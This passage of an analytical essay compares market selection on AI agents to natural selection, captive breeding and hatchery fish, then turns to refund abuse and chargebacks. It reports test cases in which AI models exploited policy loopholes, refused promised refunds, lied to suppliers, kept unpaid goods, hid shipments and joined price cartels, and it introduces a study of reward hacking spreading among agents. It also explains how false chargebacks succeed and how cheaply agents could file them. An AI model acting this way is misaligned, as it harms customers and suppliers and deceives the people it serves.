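The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of the conditions mentions genes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that AI agents will meet all three. They can do so at several levels:

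| What varies | How later versions inherit it | What makes some versions spread |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model) | Someone copies the text, often with changes | Businesses keep prompts that make money and drop the others |
| Fine-tuned version (a model with extra training for one use) | The extra training starts from an existing model | Customers choose it, or its owner retires it |
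| Whole model | Developers reuse data, designs and training methods | Developers decide what to release, and users decide what to adopt |

Inheritance is messier in AI systems than in animals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that companies borrow ideas from rivals' products, which mixes lines of descent, and that engineers can make large changes at once because they partly understand what the changes will do. AI systems could also pass on traits they acquired during use, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

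An AI agent also doesn't die when it makes a bad purchase. Its prompt disappears only if someone stops using it, which depends on what they notice and what they have to pay for.

### The dispute over whether AI systems evolve

Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish AI systems, meaning ones whose behavior spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. An agent that avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will often perform better and be copied more. Accuracy also helps an AI system spread, but so does merely appearing useful.

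Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Breeders selected meek and obedient dogs from lines that could have become aggressive, and AI developers similarly choose which models to release. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication and contrast it with blind selection, which would require AI systems to reproduce without human control. They add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

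Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios but think AI is moving toward the ecosystem scenario. They object that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which did not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. They also argue that selection continues after release, for example when a developer selects a model for docility but a platform that uses it selects for engagement.

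Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, and that chess programs have far surpassed humans without becoming harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) counter in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people can test only a system's outward behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants this in *What Does AI Want?*, but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. Rana and Singh (2026) complain in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that nobody has said how to measure when a system has crossed from one scenario to the other.

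Most of this dispute is about selfishness, but an agent can become careless without becoming selfish or escaping human control. Suppose a shop tries ten prompts for its purchasing agent and keeps the one with the lowest running costs. If suppliers refund every mistaken order, the shop may never learn that this prompt is also the least careful. The shop is a breeder in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but it breeds for carelessness by accident, through what Darwin called "unconscious selection."

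*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI is selected for being useful, and therefore for pleasing its users. A user who gets every error refunded may be pleased with a fast, careless agent, so users' choices may also favor carelessness.

### An experiment with evolving prompts

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what happens when a market selects among AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off and differed only in their system prompts.

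Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. The researchers compared three conditions, with ten runs of each:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, and tokens were free.
- In the token market, wrong answers were free, and each token an agent wrote cost 1 unit.
- In the neutral condition, there was no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

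In both markets, an agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers picked a parent from the five surviving agents with the highest profit per round and had Claude rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation." In the neutral condition, they picked the parent at random. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the rules, so they could not adapt their strategy to the market, and neither could the copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts.

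| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes in both markets were statistically significant, while those in the neutral condition were not. Final accuracy in each market also differed significantly from the neutral condition. The accuracy market's rise in token use did not differ significantly from the neutral condition, so selection may not have caused it.

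At first, an average agent lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market, because it was wrong 63% of the time, and about 209 in the token market. By the last round, an average agent made a profit of 70 in the accuracy market but still lost 60 in the token market, so agents there kept going bankrupt, at an average of two per round over the whole run. In 8 of the 10 token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

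The surviving prompts show how the agents changed. Those from the accuracy market contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations." Those from the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory."

### The cost of working out the answer

No agent in the token market gained from wrong answers. Selection for short answers lowered accuracy as a side effect, because agents that wrote less also calculated less. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from the market.

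This fits the role that maintenance cost plays in biology. Errors had no penalty in the neutral condition either, but neither did writing out the calculation, and accuracy did not fall and if anything rose. Random mutations in a gene usually do nothing or cause damage, but a language model asked to rewrite a prompt may add sensible advice. Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out this bias toward improvement. If it exists, careful prompts might not decay at all unless something selects against them.

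The experiment cannot isolate the role of maintenance cost because one market fined errors and the other charged for tokens, so the gap between 94% and 10% reflects both rules. The neutral condition is a better comparison for the token market, since errors were free in both, but it also removed agents and chose parents at random. The researchers suggest a further experiment that both fines errors and charges for tokens. If accuracy stayed high, the collapse would have depended on errors being free. If accuracy still fell, the token charge alone might be enough to make agents careless, even without a safety net.

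The experiment also used only one model and one kind of problem, and it measured accuracy, not coherence. An agent can have perfectly consistent preferences without writing out its reasoning, but consistency may still depend on reasoning. In the tests by Ajayi and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.4 was more coherent with reasoning than without it. Pressure to save tokens could therefore make agents less coherent as well as less accurate, though nobody has tested this in a market.

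### If a safety net repaid the fines

Pilgrim and colleagues did not study refunds, so the following calculation is an extension of their accuracy market. Suppose a safety net repays a share *r* of each fine. An agent with accuracy *a* then pays an average of 500(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) per round. It breaks even when this equals the 100 units it earns, which gives

*a* = 1 − 0.2/(1 − *r*)

for any *r* up to 80%. The table also shows the average profit per round at the accuracy the agents started with and at the accuracy they reached.

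| Share of fine repaid | Accuracy needed to break even | Profit at 37% accuracy | Profit at 94% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | −215 | 70 |
| 50% | 60% | −57.50 | 85 |
| 80% | 0% | 37 | 94 |
| 100% | None | 100 | 100 |

A safety net that repays part of each fine weakens the threat of bankruptcy well before it removes the advantage of being accurate. The original agents would break even once it repaid about 68% of each fine, and even an agent that was always wrong would break even at 80%. But at 80%, the accurate agent would still earn 57 units more per round than the original one. That difference would disappear only if fines were repaid in full, so copying the most profitable agents would still favor accuracy until then.

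Accuracy would spread only if agents kept copying the best prompts. In the experiment, a new agent appeared only when an old one went bankrupt. With 80% cover, no agent would go bankrupt, so none would copy the best prompts and the population would stay as inaccurate as it began. Real businesses can copy a successful rival without waiting for anyone to fail, so accuracy could still spread, though the smaller difference in profit would give them less reason to copy.

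Adding a charge for tokens makes a safety net much more damaging. Compare the agents that evolved in the accuracy market with those that evolved in the token market. The accurate ones write 283 more tokens per answer and make 0.84 fewer errors, which saves them 420 units in fines. If each token costs 1 unit, accuracy remains the more profitable choice only while the safety net repays less than about 33% of the fine. If each token costs a tenth of a unit, the threshold rises to about 93%. (The pay per answer would have to be higher to keep either type solvent at the higher token price, but this would not change which type earned more.)

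Real purchases may be closer to the case with cheap tokens. Suppose checking the date on a ticket order costs 2 cents and prevents a 400-dollar mistake once in every 1,000 orders. The check saves an average of 40 cents per order, so it pays off for an operator who bears more than 5% of the loss. An operator who gets a full refund for mistakes saves 2 cents per order by skipping the check, or 20,000 dollars over a million orders.

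### Developers who train for accuracy

The strongest objection is that developers deliberately train models to be accurate, so models need not become careless in a market where errors go unpunished. Developers can score a model on problems with known answers, and refunding a customer later doesn't change the score. In the experiment, by contrast, nobody was trying to produce correct answers. A business that saw its arithmetic service get nine out of ten answers wrong would surely change the prompt. Boudry similarly argues that AI companies retrain their models to remove deceptive behavior when they find it.

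Boudry and Friederich also note that flying has become much safer despite fierce competition among airlines and aircraft makers, helped by regulation, better engineering and passengers' preference for safe airlines. This only partly supports the objection, because airlines paid for their failures. Security lapses exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy, and no refund could have compensated the passengers. Aviation therefore shows that competition can coexist with safety when mistakes are expensive, but it doesn't show that this holds when mistakes cost nothing.

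Training also does not determine how carefully people use a model. Every agent in the experiment ran on the same trained model, and changes to the prompt alone moved its accuracy from 37% to either 94% or 10%. A developer can build a model that reasons well, and a business whose errors are refunded can then tell it to skip the reasoning. The developer may not find out, because the model still does well on the developer's own tests.

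But developers can also reduce the number of tokens that care requires. The agents needed hundreds of tokens because they were multiplying five-digit numbers in writing, without a calculator. With one, even a "silent calculator" could have been right nearly every time, and a charge for tokens would have created little market selection against accuracy.

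## Captive-bred animals after release, and agents that leave a protected market

An AI agent that skips its checks because someone else covers the cost of its errors may serve its owner well until the owner lets it pay in stablecoins, since neither side can reverse those payments. Conservation biologists have a similar problem when they breed animals with plenty of food and no predators, then release them where food is harder to find and predators are common. Many of the animals die, and a few experiments help explain why.

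### Survival after release

In 2008, Kristen Jule, Lisa Leaver and Stephen Lea reviewed 45 projects that had released carnivores of 17 species. *Revisiting the effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores*, Jule's summary in Current Conservation, reports that 32% of the captive-born animals survived, compared with 52% of wild-caught animals moved from elsewhere. Many of the captive-born animals died of starvation, gunshots or collisions with vehicles.

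More recent releases of large carnivores have gone better. In *Evaluating the performance of conservation translocations in large carnivores across the world*, Thomas, van der Merwe and colleagues (2023) collected records of 297 animals released between 2007 and 2021. Six months after release, 64% of the captive-born animals and 70% of the wild-born ones were alive in the wild. The disadvantage of captive birth may be larger than the difference between those percentages, since it remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, fencing and method of release. Some of the improvement since 2008 may be due to which projects shared their data.

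To rebuild a population, relocated animals must breed as well as survive. *The fitness consequences of wildlife conservation translocations* (Gross, Wilson and Wolak, 2023) describes desert tortoises that, four years after being moved, were as healthy and as likely to be alive as residents. But the relocated males fathered none of the 92 offspring whose paternity researchers could determine.

Gross and colleagues combined 821 comparisons between released animals and wild residents, covering 101 species and measures such as survival, growth and breeding. Released animals had 64% lower odds of doing better than residents. Applied to survival, if a resident had a 50% chance of surviving the year, a released animal would have about a 26% chance. The estimate is uncertain because there were signs of publication bias and the overall effect was no longer clearly different from zero when the researchers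 left out the most extreme results.

### Four explanations

A captive-bred animal might fail in the wild for several reasons:

- Harmful genes: captivity lets them persist, as parental care apparently did in the burying beetles.
- Adaptation to captivity: animals with traits that suit captivity leave more offspring there, even if those traits are a handicap in the wild.
- Missed learning: the animal never had to find food or escape a predator.
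- Stress of release: the animal arrives exhausted in an unfamiliar place where residents already hold the best territory.

Only the persistence of harmful genes is relaxed selection. Adaptation to captivity is redirected selection, while missed learning and stress require no genetic change.

Wild animals that biologists move directly from one place to another can show how much harm release does by itself. In the data of Gross and colleagues, these animals fared about as badly as animals released from captivity when each group was compared with residents, and the number of generations in captivity made no clear difference overall. This suggests that much of the harm comes from the move, but it isn't conclusive because the two kinds of program often involve different species.

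Where animals are released also matters. In *Factors influencing species reintroduction success* (Harding, Griffiths and Black, 2025), the people running reintroductions most often blamed failures on the habitat or release site. But they were judging their own work, and rated only 8 of 341 projects as failures.

### Evidence from hatchery steelhead

Steelhead are trout that hatch in rivers, feed at sea and return to spawn. In 2007, Hitoshi Araki, Becky Cooper and Michael Blouin reported on steelhead raised together in a hatchery on Oregon's Hood River. Some had two wild parents, and others had one wild parent and one from the hatchery. When they spawned in the wild, the fish with a hatchery parent produced 55–60% as many offspring as those with two wild parents, according to a later review, *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*.

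Missed learning and the stress of release cannot explain this difference, because both groups had the same upbringing. The disadvantage even appeared in fish that had never been in a hatchery. Scientific American's *Watering Down the Fishery Gene Pool* reports that wild-born steelhead with two hatchery parents had 37% of the reproductive success of those with two wild parents. The figure was 87% for those with one hatchery parent.

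These results suggest an inherited cause, which could be either harmful genes or adaptation to captivity. In 2012, Mark Christie and co-authors separated the two by comparing how hatchery and wild fish bred in both environments. Hatchery fish had about 15% less lifetime reproductive success than wild fish in the river but nearly twice as much in the hatchery. Harmful genes could explain the lower success in the river, but not the higher success in the hatchery.

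The 2012 study also found that the hatchery favored families that did poorly in the river. Hatchery fish whose parents had been especially successful in captivity (those with five or more siblings that returned from the sea) averaged 0.62 returning offspring when they spawned in the river, compared with 2.05 for those with fewer returning siblings.

Fast growth may be part of the reason. Hatcheries feed steelhead heavily and release them all at one year old, whereas wild steelhead usually take two years to leave for the sea. Larger fish are more likely to survive at sea, so hatcheries probably select strongly for fast growth. *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* reports that the offspring of hatchery fish grew faster in the hatchery than the offspring of wild fish did, but survived worse in the wild.

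Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding*, looked for the genes involved. They bred steelhead from another Oregon river and raised all the offspring in identical conditions. They found 385 genes whose activity differed between offspring with two hatchery parents and offspring with two wild parents. As a check, they compared offspring of hatchery mothers and wild fathers with offspring of wild mothers and hatchery fathers, and found only five such genes. The differences could still come partly from inherited chemical marks that control gene activity, rather than from selection on the genes themselves.

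In *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations*, Woodworth, Montgomery and colleagues kept 23 populations of fruit flies in comfortable conditions for 50 generations. When they moved the flies to harsher conditions meant to imitate the wild, reproductive fitness was 64% to 86% lower than in control flies. The smallest and largest populations did worst. Inbreeding had exposed harmful genes in the small ones, while the large ones had enough genetic variety to adapt closely to captivity.

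Steelhead may also adapt unusually quickly. A female lays thousands of eggs, so selection can act on far more offspring than the few cubs a tiger has. In this respect, tuning an AI agent may be more like running a hatchery than a zoo, because a developer can try thousands of variants and keep the few that score best.

### What helps

Some hatcheries limit adaptation to captivity by breeding only from wild fish. In *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead (Oncorhynchus mykiss)*, Ford, Murdoch and colleagues (2016) studied steelhead in a Washington State river. Fish with two hatchery parents had less than 20% of the reproductive success of wild fish. Hatchery females with two wild parents did at least as well as wild females, but such males had 26% to 93% of wild males' success, depending on the comparison.

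A Chinook salmon program that bred only from local wild fish also seems to have avoided most of the damage. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* covers 13 years and 7,481 fish, and mostly found no significant difference in fitness between hatchery-reared and wild fish. In some years, however, the study could have detected only a reduction of 50% or more.

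Spending less time in captivity may also help. In *Reduced fitness of Atlantic salmon released in the wild after one generation*, hatchery salmon had about 55% of wild salmon's reproductive success, largely because more of them returned after only one winter at sea. The reduction was smaller among fish released at a younger age.

Training can teach captive-bred animals skills they missed learning. *Reintroduction of Captive Tigers* notes that tiger cubs normally learn to hunt from their mothers, which captive cubs rarely can. In 2007, Debra Shier and Donald Owings found that young prairie dogs that had trained with an experienced adult were more likely to be alive a year after release than those that had trained without one. A review of 91 bird reintroduction projects found that offering wild food before release was crucial, according to BirdGuides' *Behaviour-based management is key to avian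 reintroduction projects*.

Poor skills may sometimes be inherited rather than caused by missed learning. *Effects of domestication and captive breeding on reaction to moving objects* found that masu salmon from a long-captive line avoided threats less well than the first captive generation from wild parents. If the problem is inherited, training may correct only part of it.

Biologists also try gradual release, in which they hold animals at the site for a while before letting them go. Thomas and colleagues found that 82% of large carnivores survived six months after a gradual release, compared with 60% after an immediate one. Gradual release costs more, so the projects that used it may have been better funded in other ways. *Tailoring Release Protocols to Individual Species and Sites* tested immediate and delayed release in an Australian reserve and found that neither led to better survival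 overall.

Gross and colleagues grouped training, gradual release and similar measures as enrichment. They estimated a 58% probability that enriched animals would do better than wild residents, compared with 6% for animals without enrichment. Few studies had tested both, and the estimate for enriched animals was so uncertain that their odds could be anywhere from a hundredth of the residents' to nine times as high. Enrichment probably helps, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

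### An agent that moves to irreversible payments

Suppose a shop spends a year tuning its purchasing agent on card payments, while banks or suppliers reverse most bad orders. The shop then lets the agent pay in stablecoins. Each explanation for the animals' failures has a counterpart in the agent's case.

A flaw such as misreading foreign date formats may have survived because refunds covered the losses, much as a harmful gene persists in captivity. The agent may also have adapted to refunds, for instance by ordering from two suppliers at once and canceling the slower order. It may never have learned to verify a payment address. Or the stablecoin system may be unfamiliar, in which case even a careful agent would struggle at first.

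The shop could distinguish these explanations much as the biologists did. It would run the tuned agent and a copy saved before tuning in both markets:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both agents do badly with stablecoins | The new system is unfamiliar, or neither agent ever learned a skill it requires |
| The tuned agent is no better with refunds and is worse with stablecoins | The tuning let useful habits decay |
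| The tuned agent is better with refunds and worse with stablecoins | The agent adapted to refunds |

The last result would match the steelhead. It would also be the easiest to miss, because the shop would see its agent improve all year.

### Training behind a safety shield

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, offers a closer parallel than animals do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Mohammed Alshiekh and co-authors, introduced a method that puts a second program, called a shield, between the learner and its environment. The shield uses a model of the environment to identify actions that could lead to a forbidden outcome. It either removes those actions from the learner's options in advance or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

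The way the designer assigns the reward after the shield replaces an unsafe action partly determines whether the learner comes to depend on the shield. Alshiekh and co-authors note that if the learner receives the reward for the safe action as if it had chosen that action itself, unsafe choices may become part of its best strategy, so the shield has to stay on after training. Penalizing the unsafe choice instead gives the learner a reason to avoid it, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee safety without the shield.

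The earlier ticket-order example shows the difference. In it, a 2-cent date check prevents a 400-dollar mistake once in every 1,000 orders. Suppose a shield corrects every wrong order during training.

- If the agent gets full credit for corrected orders, skipping the check earns it 2 cents more per order, so it learns to skip. Without the shield, it then loses an average of 40 cents per order to save 2.
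- If each correction costs the agent a penalty of 50 dollars, skipping costs it an average of 5 cents per order, so it learns to check. Any penalty above 20 dollars is enough.
- If the shield removes wrong dates from the menu in advance, the agent never tries one and has no use for the check. What it does without the shield depends on what it knew before training.

A penalty can therefore keep an agent careful even though no mistake ever reaches a customer. It works like a refund with a clear notice, except that training responds to the penalty automatically, whereas a person might ignore the notice.

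Experiments show that agents can avoid becoming dependent on a shield. Steven Carr and co-authors reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023) that agents in simulated environments stayed safe when the researchers disabled the shield after an initial period of learning. In 2021, Nolan Wagener, Byron Boots and Ching-An Cheng described a method that penalizes the learner whenever a safety mechanism intervenes, and proved limits on how unsafe the resulting policy could be without that mechanism.

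Other work aims for good performance with the protection left on. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2025), Federico Pizarro Bejarano and co-authors trained drone controllers with a safety filter, which corrects unsafe commands much as a shield does. The controllers learned to account for the filter and performed up to 20% better than conventionally trained ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter need not reduce a learner's eventual performance, as long as the learner keeps using it. Neither result implies that the policy would be safe with the filter off.

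None of these experiments involved purchases, and a shield works differently from a refund. A shield has to recognize a bad action to block it before it does harm, so it can also give the learner feedback on what was wrong. A refund comes after the harm, often to the owner's account, and the agent's training data may still record the purchase as a success.

### Testing, retraining and restoring

Developers can find out much more before release than biologists can. If an agent makes one serious error per 1,000 orders, a simulation of 10,000 orders will reveal about ten, with no real money at risk. A team releasing 20 tigers can't run a comparable test. But a simulation contains only the dangers its designers thought to include. One built from records of card purchases may leave out sellers who vanish after payment, because refunds gave the shop little reason to record who they were.

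Developers can also retrain an agent in weeks or restore a saved version, which serves much the same purpose as breeding from wild fish. Conservationists can use wild fish only while a wild population remains, whereas a saved model does not age or die. Restoring a model works only if the shop kept a version from before the tuning, and the agent loses whatever else it learned that year.

The shop can also release the agent gradually, starting with small stablecoin payments and having a person approve each one. The agent then gains real experience of the new market while its mistakes still cost little. This works only if someone compares the agent's orders with what the shop wanted and uses the errors to correct the agent. If the approver fixes each order without recording why, the agent is still shielded from its mistakes and gets full credit for the corrected orders.

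Speed can also hurt the shop. An agent that places 500 orders an hour and makes one 400-dollar error per 1,000 orders loses an average of 4,800 dollars a day. If the shop takes a month to notice, it loses about 144,000 dollars, and restoring last month's version will not recover the money.

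## Refund abuse, friendly fraud and other ways of exploiting protection

A purchasing agent that orders from two suppliers and cancels the slower order uses refunds in a way the suppliers never intended. It does this without lying, though many people who exploit refunds do lie. If safety nets redirect selection rather than just weaken it, agents that are good at collecting refunds should do better than agents that are only careful.

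### Five ways to get a refund

Suppose five customers each pay 60 dollars for headphones, and each gets the money back.

- Honest confusion: the customer doesn't recognize the shop's name on a card statement and reports the charge as fraud.
- Moral hazard: the customer doesn't check whether the headphones fit their phone, because returns are free, and truthfully says so when returning them.
- Friendly fraud: the customer remembers the order but tells the bank that someone else must have used the card.
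- Refund abuse: the customer tells the shop that the parcel never arrived, while wearing the headphones.
- Chargeback gaming: the customer chooses this shop because it never contests small disputes, then disputes the charge.

Card networks often can't tell confused customers from dishonest ones. Visa uses "friendly fraud" and "first-party misuse" interchangeably, and its *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) defines first-party misuse as cardholders reporting fraud on transactions they authorized. That definition covers both kinds of customer. RapidCents, a payment company, says banks use the same dispute code for stolen cards, hijacked accounts and purchases by relatives.

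### A chargeback step by step

Suppose the lying customer paid with a US Visa credit card.

1. The customer tells the bank that issued the card, "I did not make this purchase." US law typically limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, and network rules usually reduce it to zero, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*.
2. The bank credits the customer and files a fraud dispute, usually within 120 days of the purchase.
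3. Visa assigns the loss automatically when the bank files, as SeamlessChex explains. The merchant's own bank, called the acquirer, then takes the 60 dollars from the merchant.
4. The merchant has 30 days to contest the dispute through the acquirer, with evidence that the customer took part in the purchase.
5. If the two banks still disagree, one of them can ask Visa to decide. Chargeflow gives a deadline of 10 days for this and a ruling fee of $600.

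A false claim can succeed at several of these steps. The issuing bank has only the customer's word at first, and it doesn't want to offend a customer whose card really was stolen. The merchant may miss the deadline or have no useful evidence. A claim that a parcel never arrived follows a different process, in which Visa doesn't assign the loss automatically, but a merchant without proof of delivery will probably still lose the dispute.

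The ruling fee also discourages merchants from pursuing small disputes. If the losing side pays the $600, a merchant trying to recover $60 needs at least a 91% chance of winning to make a ruling worthwhile. For the $400 concert tickets, a 60% chance would be enough. The customer's bank risks the same fee, so it may also drop a weak case.

### How common false claims are

Most published estimates of friendly fraud come from firms that sell fraud prevention, and these firms have an interest in making it look common. Central banks publish figures on card fraud, but a cardholder's successful lie would usually appear in those figures as a stolen card.

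Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. This total includes honest disputes, and Visa published it while announcing six dispute tools of its own. From 2019 to 2025, the number of payments Visa processed rose from about 138 billion to more than 250 billion, according to its annual reports, so disputes per payment fell by about a quarter.

Visa also estimated in 2023 that new evidence rules could save small businesses over $1 billion worldwide in five years. This is a forecast of the savings from one remedy and doesn't measure the total cost of false claims. We therefore can't determine from the public figures whether friendly fraud is becoming more common.

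### When a false claim pays

A person who doesn't mind lying should file a false claim when

*pR* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the claim succeeds, *R* is the refund and *c* is the cost of claiming. The cost includes the claimant's time and the risk of punishment.

Suppose false claims succeed half the time, and each takes 15 dollars' worth of the claimant's time. The claimant also has a 2% chance of losing an account they value at 500 dollars, which adds an average of 10 dollars. The total cost is 25 dollars, so a false claim is profitable only on orders above 50 dollars.

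If an AI agent can file a claim for 10 cents, the total cost falls to 10.10 dollars, and false claims become profitable on any order above 20.20 dollars. An agent could also learn which shops rarely contest disputes, which would raise *p*. PayPal warns sellers that AI systems may file chargebacks automatically, including false claims about missing parcels, and that at scale even a small error rate can produce many claims.

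Automation also helps honest customers. Someone with a 90% chance of recovering 12 dollars they are owed won't spend 15 dollars' worth of time on a claim, but their agent will file it for 10 cents. A jump in claims after agents become common would therefore not prove that abuse has increased.

Merchants can automate too. One of Visa's new tools writes responses to disputes and predicts which ones the merchant can win. If such tools cut the success rate of false claims from 50% to 30%, the smallest order worth lying about rises to about 34 dollars. In this example, more orders are still open to abuse than before either side automated.

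### Dispute limits and evidence rules

Visa puts pressure on merchants and their banks, called acquirers, to keep disputes down. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) describes Visa's monitoring ratio as the number of disputes, plus fraud reports that did not lead to a dispute, divided by the number of settled payments. The limit for US merchants is 1.5%. According to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025), acquirers with an overall ratio between 0.5% and 0.7% have had to pay $4 for each fraud or dispute record since January 2026. An acquirer with 10 million payments a month and a ratio of 0.6% would owe $240,000 a month, so it has a strong reason to drop merchants with many disputes.

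The limits on disputes can also help abusers. A merchant just below the 1.5% limit may prefer to refund a customer it believes is lying, because another dispute could cost it far more than 60 dollars. A customer who knows this can ask for a refund and hint that they will otherwise dispute the charge through their bank.

Visa's evidence rules are a more direct defense against false claims. Before April 2023, according to Visa, a merchant could show that the IP address, email address, physical address and telephone number all matched an earlier undisputed purchase. The newer rules, called Compelling Evidence 3.0, require two earlier undisputed purchases, at least 120 days old, that share two details with the disputed one. At least one of those details must be the IP address or the device. If the purchases meet these conditions, Visa treats the fraud claim as invalid, according to Chargebacks911.

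Visa has since made these rules easier to use. In October 2025, Visa began checking some US purchases against them automatically. Since April 2026, merchants have been able to use the same evidence to answer fraud reports that never became chargebacks. On October 24, 2026, Visa expanded parts of the rules for online fraud disputes. RapidCents says this expansion could give merchants and acquirers more opportunities to respond.

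An abuser can still get around the rules by never buying from the same shop often enough to leave a pattern, or by claiming that the parcel never arrived, because the rules apply only to claims of fraud. Matching may also work badly for purchases by AI agents, because many users can share one platform's servers, so a match is weak evidence that the customer took part.

Signed records could help settle disputes over agents' purchases. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a Google protocol that stores the user's instructions and the final purchase as two signed records. A customer who signed both would struggle to claim that someone else placed the order, but the records would not show whether the parcel arrived. PayPal advises sellers to track shipments and get signatures where appropriate. It also covers sellers against some false claims, but only if they have proof of shipment or delivery and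 answer its questions on time. Sellers therefore still have a reason to take care.

### Splitting large deposits among banks

Bank customers can stretch their protection without lying. The $250,000 limit on US deposit insurance applies at each bank separately, so a company with $2 million can insure all of it by using eight banks. A deposit network saves the company the trouble of opening eight accounts. The company deals with one bank, which places $1.75 million at seven other banks in the network and receives the same amount from their customers. The bank therefore keeps its funding, and the company has no uninsured money to worry about.

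The network makes the insurance rules easier to use, much as an AI agent makes claims easier to file. Calling these networks abuse would be unfair, since Congress has made them easier to use. But they undermine the idea that the $250,000 limit gives large depositors a reason to watch their bank.

In the 1980s, brokers split large sums into insured deposits at savings and loan associations that paid high interest rates. Some of these associations were weak and put the money into risky investments. US regulators tried to restrict insurance for brokered deposits in 1984, but the courts blocked them, and Congress restricted the practice at troubled institutions in 1989. The depositors had a coherent goal, the highest interest rate they could get without risk, and they pursued it legally.

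### An airline's no-change rule

AI agents can also find loopholes in rules. In a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to follow an airline's policy against changing basic economy bookings. According to The Decoder, the model was supposed to refuse such requests. Instead, it proposed upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flight, because passengers with any ticket could upgrade and passengers with better tickets could change flights.

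Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes another loophole, in which the model treated canceling and rebooking as different from changing a booking. Anthropic thought the behavior appeared to come from empathy for customers in difficult circumstances. Clearer policy wording removed both loopholes.

The model showed that it could plan several steps ahead to get around a rule, but it had little to gain, because the benefit went to the passenger and the benchmark marked the answers as wrong. It also isn't clear that the model did anything wrong, since each step complied with the policy as written. A person who deliberately bought basic economy tickets to use this workaround would be doing something closer to chargeback gaming.

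### Refunds in a simulated vending business

Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to send it, according to Inc. Claude World quotes the model's end-of-year notes, which list "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Claude Opus 5 later paid customers a total of $8.54 across six runs in which it competed with other models, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

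These models withheld protection from customers rather than exploiting it. If refusing refunds costs the business nothing, an agent whose only goal is a higher balance has no reason to pay them. Chargebacks exist partly to protect customers from such sellers, which is a reason not to make them too hard for customers to win.

Some models also profited from other people's mistakes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for, and that Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The table shows each model's average year-end balance when it ran a machine alone, but some of the conduct comes from separate games against other models.

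| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed price cartels and paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |

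Andon Labs describes the benchmark as a test of whether models can stay coherent over a long period. By that measure, the most successful model was also the most honest in the table, but honesty doesn't guarantee success. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than several earlier Claude models but earned less and fell for scam suppliers.

### Cheating that spreads once a system accepts it

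In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how agents respond when they see someone else get away with breaking a rule. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were instructed to report any task they could not complete and not to write code specially to pass a test. Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

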